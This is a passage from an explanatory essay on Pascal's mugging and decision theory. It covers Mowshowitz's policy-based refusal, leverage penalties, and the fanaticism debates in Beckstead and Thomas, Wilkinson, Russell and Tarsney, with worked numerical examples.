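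### Mowshowitz's policy

Mowshowitz wanted to refuse at first and pay later without relying on a leverage penalty or a ceiling. He would turn down the first offer, even though he thinks the stranger is far more likely than five in a googolplex to be a Matrix Lord. Once the sky opened, he would pay, even though he would still think he was probably dreaming, hypnotised or insane. His decision depends on whether the mugger, or anyone else, stands to gain by lying.

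A stranger with only a story gains five dollars if you believe it, and if people are known to pay for such stories, other strangers will start telling them. But someone who can split the sky has easier ways to get money, and staging the display would cost more than five dollars. He could also have asked for much more. He may still be lying for some odd reason, such as a bet with another Matrix Lord, but paying him does not give ordinary fraudsters an opportunity.

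This argument draws on functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way and everyone who predicts what such people will do. Mowshowitz gives the example of armed robbers, who carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint. If people also paid robbers who pointed bananas at them, robbers would point bananas. Similarly, an agent with only the mugger's word to go on should treat offers of 3↑↑↑3 and 3↑↑↑↑3 lives the same, because rewarding larger numbers encourages people to name them.

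### The chance that the offer is real

A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay pointed out that his reasons against paying all concern ordinary real-world losses. Without a leverage penalty, a tiny chance of saving a googolplex lives far outweighs those losses. Suppose paying muggers somehow encouraged enough fraud to kill ten billion people. A 10⁻¹⁵ chance of saving a googolplex lives would still save 10^(10¹⁰⁰ − 15) lives in expectation, so an agent that values lives linearly should adopt the policy of paying.

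Mennen had also used policy choice in the example with many copies of you, but doubted that the policy would affect fraud much, because people don't go around claiming to be Matrix Lords and few would learn that the trick worked on you. An agent that worried about liars could pay until they became too frequent or asked for too much. If it really valued 3↑↑↑3 lives at 3↑↑↑3 times one life, it would pay every liar and then look desperately for more money. Mowshowitz, however, put the chance that someone would try the mugging on him for fun within a year at one in ten or more.

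One of his answers to the commenter was that his policy also matters beyond Earth, because people in other simulated worlds reason as he does, and the Matrix Lords may too. If the Matrix Lords' own civilisation had spent its industrial age falling for false Matrix Lords, it might never have built any simulations. He also estimated that people as a whole could expect to gain at most about one life each by paying such muggers, because not everyone in the simulations can have power over a googolplex others. This estimate is close to Hanson's counting argument, but applied to policies instead of priors. Like Christiano's reply about ordinary decisions in a large universe, it works only if the totals are finite.

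Mowshowitz also says that he chooses his policy before he meets a mugger, when he gives almost no weight to the possibility of a real offer. Hearing the claim raises its probability from about 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3 to something he could write with ordinary exponents, and seeing the sky open raises it to one that needs no exponent. He admits that these jumps are inconsistent and, like Yudkowsky, blames limited computing power. But he keeps his earlier policy, so he doesn't pay until he sees the sky open. This answer relies on the same infinitesimal prior that makes someone a Muggle. The method of imaginary updates also applies, since Mowshowitz already knows that merely hearing the claim will raise his probability.

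His remaining answer is that ordinary Bayesian reasoning often works much like a leverage penalty, because most people who seem to have vast influence don't have it. He called determining the size of this discount a hard problem. If the discount doesn't grow in proportion to N, a mugger can outweigh it by naming a larger number.

Mowshowitz acknowledged that bounded utility or risk aversion would also let him refuse. He preferred not to depend on either, partly because of the implications for AI. He argued that even if each person's values are bounded, the combined values of an effectively unlimited number of people may not be, and an advanced AI might be built to serve them all. A commenter replied that an AI's designers need not give people who don't yet exist any more weight than they already do under their own values.

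*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* accepts part of the policy argument: Yudkowsky's original mugger makes a threat, and an agent known to ignore threats will receive fewer of them. But its author knows of no good way for such a policy to deal with beings that want to mug people for its own sake, whether or not the mugging works. A ceiling on value limits how much even these beings can put at stake.

A ceiling on value also lets ordinary fraud change the agent's decision. In the worked example, the bare offer was worth five cents, so the bounded agent would pay a penny to anyone who asked. If a policy of paying attracted a hundred times as many liars, the chance that any particular mugger was honest would fall from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁷, the offer would be worth a twentieth of a cent, and the agent should refuse. Without a ceiling, the same increase in lying would only divide a googolplex by another hundred,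 leaving the offer worth far more than a penny.

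## Philosophers on ruling out vast payoffs in advance, 2020 to 2026

Like Mennen and Mowshowitz, philosophers who write about tiny chances of vast value mostly take the probabilities as given. They ask how to rank the gambles, and every ranking they have examined has consequences that are hard to accept. An agent with a leverage penalty seems to avoid this problem, because it doesn't believe that anyone has offered it such a gamble.

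### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept this and every later trade, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years. You die that night, since the ticket had less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, about the chance of tossing 72 heads in a row.

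Every trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking gambles must have at least one of three faults:

- **Recklessness.** For any sure good, however great, and any probability, however tiny, there is some larger finite good that is worth giving up the sure thing for, even at that probability.
- **Timidity.** Sometimes no finite increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
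- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method. If a ranking is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight loss of probability. You can therefore start with a sure payoff and keep trading it for a better gamble with a slightly lower probability, until the probability is as low as you like. If the ranking is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff, so the ranking is reckless.

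A ceiling on value, like Mennen's, makes an agent timid. A reckless agent, by contrast, prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible, and could use their resources to build a utopia. If they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything searching for an infinite payoff, while becoming ever more certain that they would not find one.

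### How far would a leverage agent trade?

Suppose that the devil's tickets save lives instead of adding years. An agent with a leverage penalty gives prior odds of 1/N that a ticket for N lives is genuine. If it has evidence of a billion to one that the devil keeps his word, the formula from Yudkowsky's first reply gives these results:

| Trades made | Lives the ticket saves | Devil's stated probability | Agent's probability | Expected lives saved |
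|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 997 |
| 9 | One billion | 99.1% | 49.6% | 496 million |
| 12 | One trillion | 98.8% | 0.0987% | 987.1 million |
| 13 | Ten trillion | 98.7% | 0.00987% | 987.0 million |

The agent makes twelve trades and refuses the thirteenth. The devil says that the thirteenth trade lowers the probability by a tenth of a per cent, but the agent estimates that it lowers it by about 90%, because a ticket for ten times as many lives is about ten times less likely to be genuine. The refusal is therefore not timid, and the agent can agree that anyone who really had a 98.7% chance of saving ten trillion lives should prefer it to a 98.8% chance of saving one trillion.

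The agent's ranking of gambles is still reckless. The penalty only keeps the agent from believing that it faces the gambles in which recklessness would matter. Beckstead and Thomas lean towards treating the probabilities in their story as epistemic, so those probabilities already include any doubts about the devil. A defender of the penalty has to reply that no rational person could have those probabilities.

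Beckstead and Thomas suggest that people who reject reckless gambles may be thinking of tricks, hallucinations and faulty evidence, which thought experiments with exact probabilities leave out. Without these worries, they write, reckless behaviour might be reasonable.

### The case for a dogmatic prior

Critics often call this answer dogmatic. Its defenders in online discussions admit that it seems to fit beliefs to decisions, which commenters on Yudkowsky's post had complained about.

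They reply that Occam's razor has no better foundation than a penalty on vast stakes. Nobody can show from experience that simple patterns tend to continue without already assuming that they do, and we accept the razor because we could learn nothing without it. Similarly, they argue, an agent with unbounded values can't compare its options unless it starts with the penalty. If the world doesn't fit the penalty, the agent had no way to choose well anyway.

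One critic objected that many other assumptions also make learning possible, such as a preference for simple hypotheses with one arbitrary exception. More important here, Occam's razor still lets the agent learn that a complicated claim is true, because 400 bits of evidence can overcome a complexity penalty of 400 bits. A penalty that no evidence can overcome prevents the agent from learning certain things at all. The agent could also make choices without such a penalty by adopting a ceiling on value.

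Some defenders go further and give infinite payoffs a probability of zero. A critic objected that if they woke up in what appeared to be the biblical heaven, they would still have to be certain after thousands of years there that it would end. No experience could convince these defenders that an infinite payoff is real, while the reckless researchers have the opposite problem, since no experience could persuade them to stop looking for one.

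One defender answered that a probability only describes how someone will choose between bets, so a tiny one need not express certainty about the world. The defender would rather bet on 1,000 heads in a row than on the mugger's honesty. That sounds reasonable before anything has happened, but suppose the sky then tears open, and this is evidence of a billion to one in the mugger's favor. If the defender follows Bayes' rule, they should still rather bet on 970 heads in a row than on the mugger's honesty.

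Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to base such a prior on experience, suggesting that someone might learn from life that the value of their actions follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) or a log-normal one, which allows more extreme values. Under both, the probability of a value N eventually falls much faster than 1/N. With a normal distribution, the chance that an action is more than 40 standard deviations better than average is about 4 × 10⁻³⁵⁰. With a log-normal one whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the chance that an action is at least ten billion times as valuable as the median is about 10⁻¹¹⁷. An agent that treated either curve as exact would become a Muggle at far smaller stakes than a googolplex lives.

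### What happens when the evidence arrives

Defenders of a 1/N prior accept that evidence can overcome it, and that the agent will then take some long shots. They see nothing wrong with this. For example, in a close election that affects N people, one vote may have about a 1/N chance of deciding the result, and they think that chance can be a good reason to vote. They object only to the argument that you must act on a possibility just because you can't rule it out.

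The penalty therefore postpones the paradox without solving it. Let B be the largest likelihood ratio that an agent's evidence can reach, or 1/q in the earlier notation. If N is well below B, the agent can become confident that N lives depend on it, and its ranking of gambles must then be reckless, timid or non-transitive, like anyone else's. If N is far above B, the agent is a Muggle. Changing the steepness of the penalty doesn't help, because a steeper penalty produces a Muggle at smaller stakes and a gentler one doesn't stop the mugger.

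Gambles can become paradoxical with payoffs far smaller than a googolplex. Suppose each trade doubles the number of lives saved and lowers the probability of saving them by 10%. After 132 trades, you have exchanged one certain life for a less than one-in-a-million chance of saving about 5 × 10³⁹. That is far fewer than the 10⁸⁰ life-centuries that Yudkowsky said could depend on humanity. He argued that, in that case, looking around a room provides enough evidence to overcome the penalty.

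Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, discusses a real argument of this kind. Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled other galaxies, and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁴ would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly. Someone who gave up saving those lives to reduce the risk by that amount would almost certainly achieve nothing. If Yudkowsky is right about the evidence from an ordinary room, the leverage penalty gives no reason to reject Bostrom's conclusion.

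To accept all 50,000 trades in the original chain, the leverage agent would need much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 10^49,996, or 166,000 bits. No check on fraud or illusion could make q small enough for that. At that scale the agent avoids recklessness only because it can't learn that the devil is honest. Kokotajlo's argument from hypothetical updates relies on the same weakness.

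### A draw with known odds

Beckstead and Thomas also describe a gamble that depends on a raffle rather than a stranger's word, which makes a Muggle's disbelief harder to defend. If someone draws the golden ticket, which has a 10% chance of happening, a machine saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to redesign the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives, but with a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. The next design saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if the same fault occurs. After a thousand redesigns, the machine saves 10^1,003 lives, or none if the fault occurs. Each redesign saves vastly more lives if the machine works, and at most one fewer if the unlikely fault occurs.

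An agent with a leverage penalty can confirm by inspection that the raffle is fair. It has no reason to think that the prize affects which ticket comes out, so all its doubt must be about whether the machine works. It would need about 3,300 bits of evidence to reach even odds that the final design works.

The conflict is sharper if the draw decides who will have the influence. Suppose that a thousand people hold one ticket each, and the winner will decide whether a googolplex others live. Let r be the probability that the prize is real. If it is, each holder has one chance in a thousand of winning. The leverage penalty limits each holder's probability of having this influence to about 1/N, so

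r / 1,000 ≤ 1/N, and therefore r ≤ 1,000/N

Every ticket holder must be practically certain that the prize is fake, even before the draw. A neighbour without a ticket has no such influence, so he may examine the same machine and conclude that it works. Buying a ticket would then be overwhelming evidence that the machine is broken. The agent can avoid this by extending the penalty to everyone who lives near the machine, as a commenter suggested for the bystanders under the torn sky, but then everyone nearby would, like Pascal's Muggle, reject even strong evidence that the machine works.

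A known chance device therefore makes the Muggle's position worse. The agent can no longer hide its disbelief behind a vague estimate of the odds, and must reject a mechanism it has tested, solely because the prize is so large. Its position is still consistent, since a fair draw does not prove that the prize exists.

### Dyson's Wager

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that we should accept recklessness, which it calls Fanaticism. In the opening example, you can give 2,000 dollars to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria, or to research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that would be common in the far future. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued that in a universe with the right structure, a computer could run forever on a finite amount of energy if it hibernated from time to time. A donation to the research would therefore have a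 tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives.

Wilkinson stipulates that a sensible person gives this a probability above zero. Our universe probably has the wrong structure, but Wilkinson's argument needs only the possibility that it has the right one. A leverage penalty makes the probability zero, because 1/N is zero when N is infinite. If cosmologists discovered that the universe had the right structure, an agent using the penalty would have to reject either the discovery or its own influence on what followed. Yudkowsky's story of the dark-energy equations raises the same problem, but with invented physics instead of a published proposal.

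The finite version of Fanaticism does not conflict with the penalty. Wilkinson fixes a probability and asks for a payoff large enough to make the gamble worthwhile. Under the penalty, the probability falls as the payoff rises, so an agent that applies it can accept Wilkinson's conclusion about gambles with fixed probabilities and deny that it faces such gambles. By accepting the conclusion, the agent avoids the problems that Wilkinson finds in rejecting Fanaticism. One is that the ranking of two gambles may change when you multiply all their payoffs by the same number. Another is that a tiny difference in probability may matter more than any difference in payoff.

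Wilkinson does weaken one motive for adopting the penalty, the feeling that paying the mugger must be wrong. People are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If intuition fails at a probability of 1%, it is a poor guide to what an agent should believe when the probability is one in a googolplex.

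### Preferences that learning would reverse

In Wilkinson's last argument, as Russell retells it, someone who rejects Fanaticism may prefer a risky gamble to a safe one while they are unsure how much good happened in the ancient Indus Valley. But they know that they would no longer prefer it, whatever archaeologists discovered. Wilkinson finds it absurd to ignore a judgement that you know you would make with more information.

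This relies on a principle Russell calls Negative Reflection, which holds that if, whatever you learned, one option would not be better than another, then it is not better now. Russell proves that Fanaticism itself conflicts with this principle, given the modest assumption that improving a gamble's outcomes without changing their probabilities makes the gamble better.

The proof uses a version of the St Petersburg game. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n flips, the game saves 2ⁿ lives. Each possible result adds one life to the expected total, which is therefore infinite. A second game has its own coin and the same rules but always saves one extra life, so it is clearly better than the first. However, the number of lives it saves will always be finite, so once you learned that number, you would rather have the first game, still unplayed. You prefer the second game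 now, although you know that learning its result, whatever it is, would make you prefer the first.

A leverage penalty prevents this reversal. Suppose again that the agent has evidence of a billion to one in favour of the game's promises, and that it doubts larger prizes in proportion to their size. The expected number of lives saved is

Σ 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ × 10⁹ / (10⁹ + 2ⁿ) ≈ 29

So the agent would not exchange a result of 32 lives for a new game. Each further bit of evidence makes the game worth about one more life, so a finite amount of evidence gives it a finite value. This defends the penalty better than the mugger's story does, because it allows unbounded values without preferences that the agent is certain to reverse once it learns more. But it works only if the agent can never become sure that the game will pay every prize, however large. Bounded utility also prevents these reversals, without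 this restriction on what the agent can believe.

Russell leaves open whether Fanaticism is true, but thinks we should give significant probability to very good and very bad outcomes, because there are infinitely many live possibilities for what our universe is like. Like Christiano's similar objection, this counts more against a prior that rules out vast universes than against Hanson's original argument.

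Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a way to refuse long shots without changing any beliefs. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. Tarsney suggests that rationality may require only that we avoid dominated options. This requirement guides more decisions than it seems to, because people who care about the total value in the world are very unsure how much there already is. When they add this uncertainty to both options, the one with the higher expected value often becomes dominant. This happens less easily when that option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of an astronomical payoff.

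An agent that follows Tarsney's rule can assign the mugger's honesty whatever probability the evidence supports and still keep its five dollars. It can also learn that he is honest, so it is not a Muggle. But when neither option dominates, the rule permits both, so the agent may just as rationally give the mugger everything it owns. Russell calls this rejection of Fanaticism "half-hearted".
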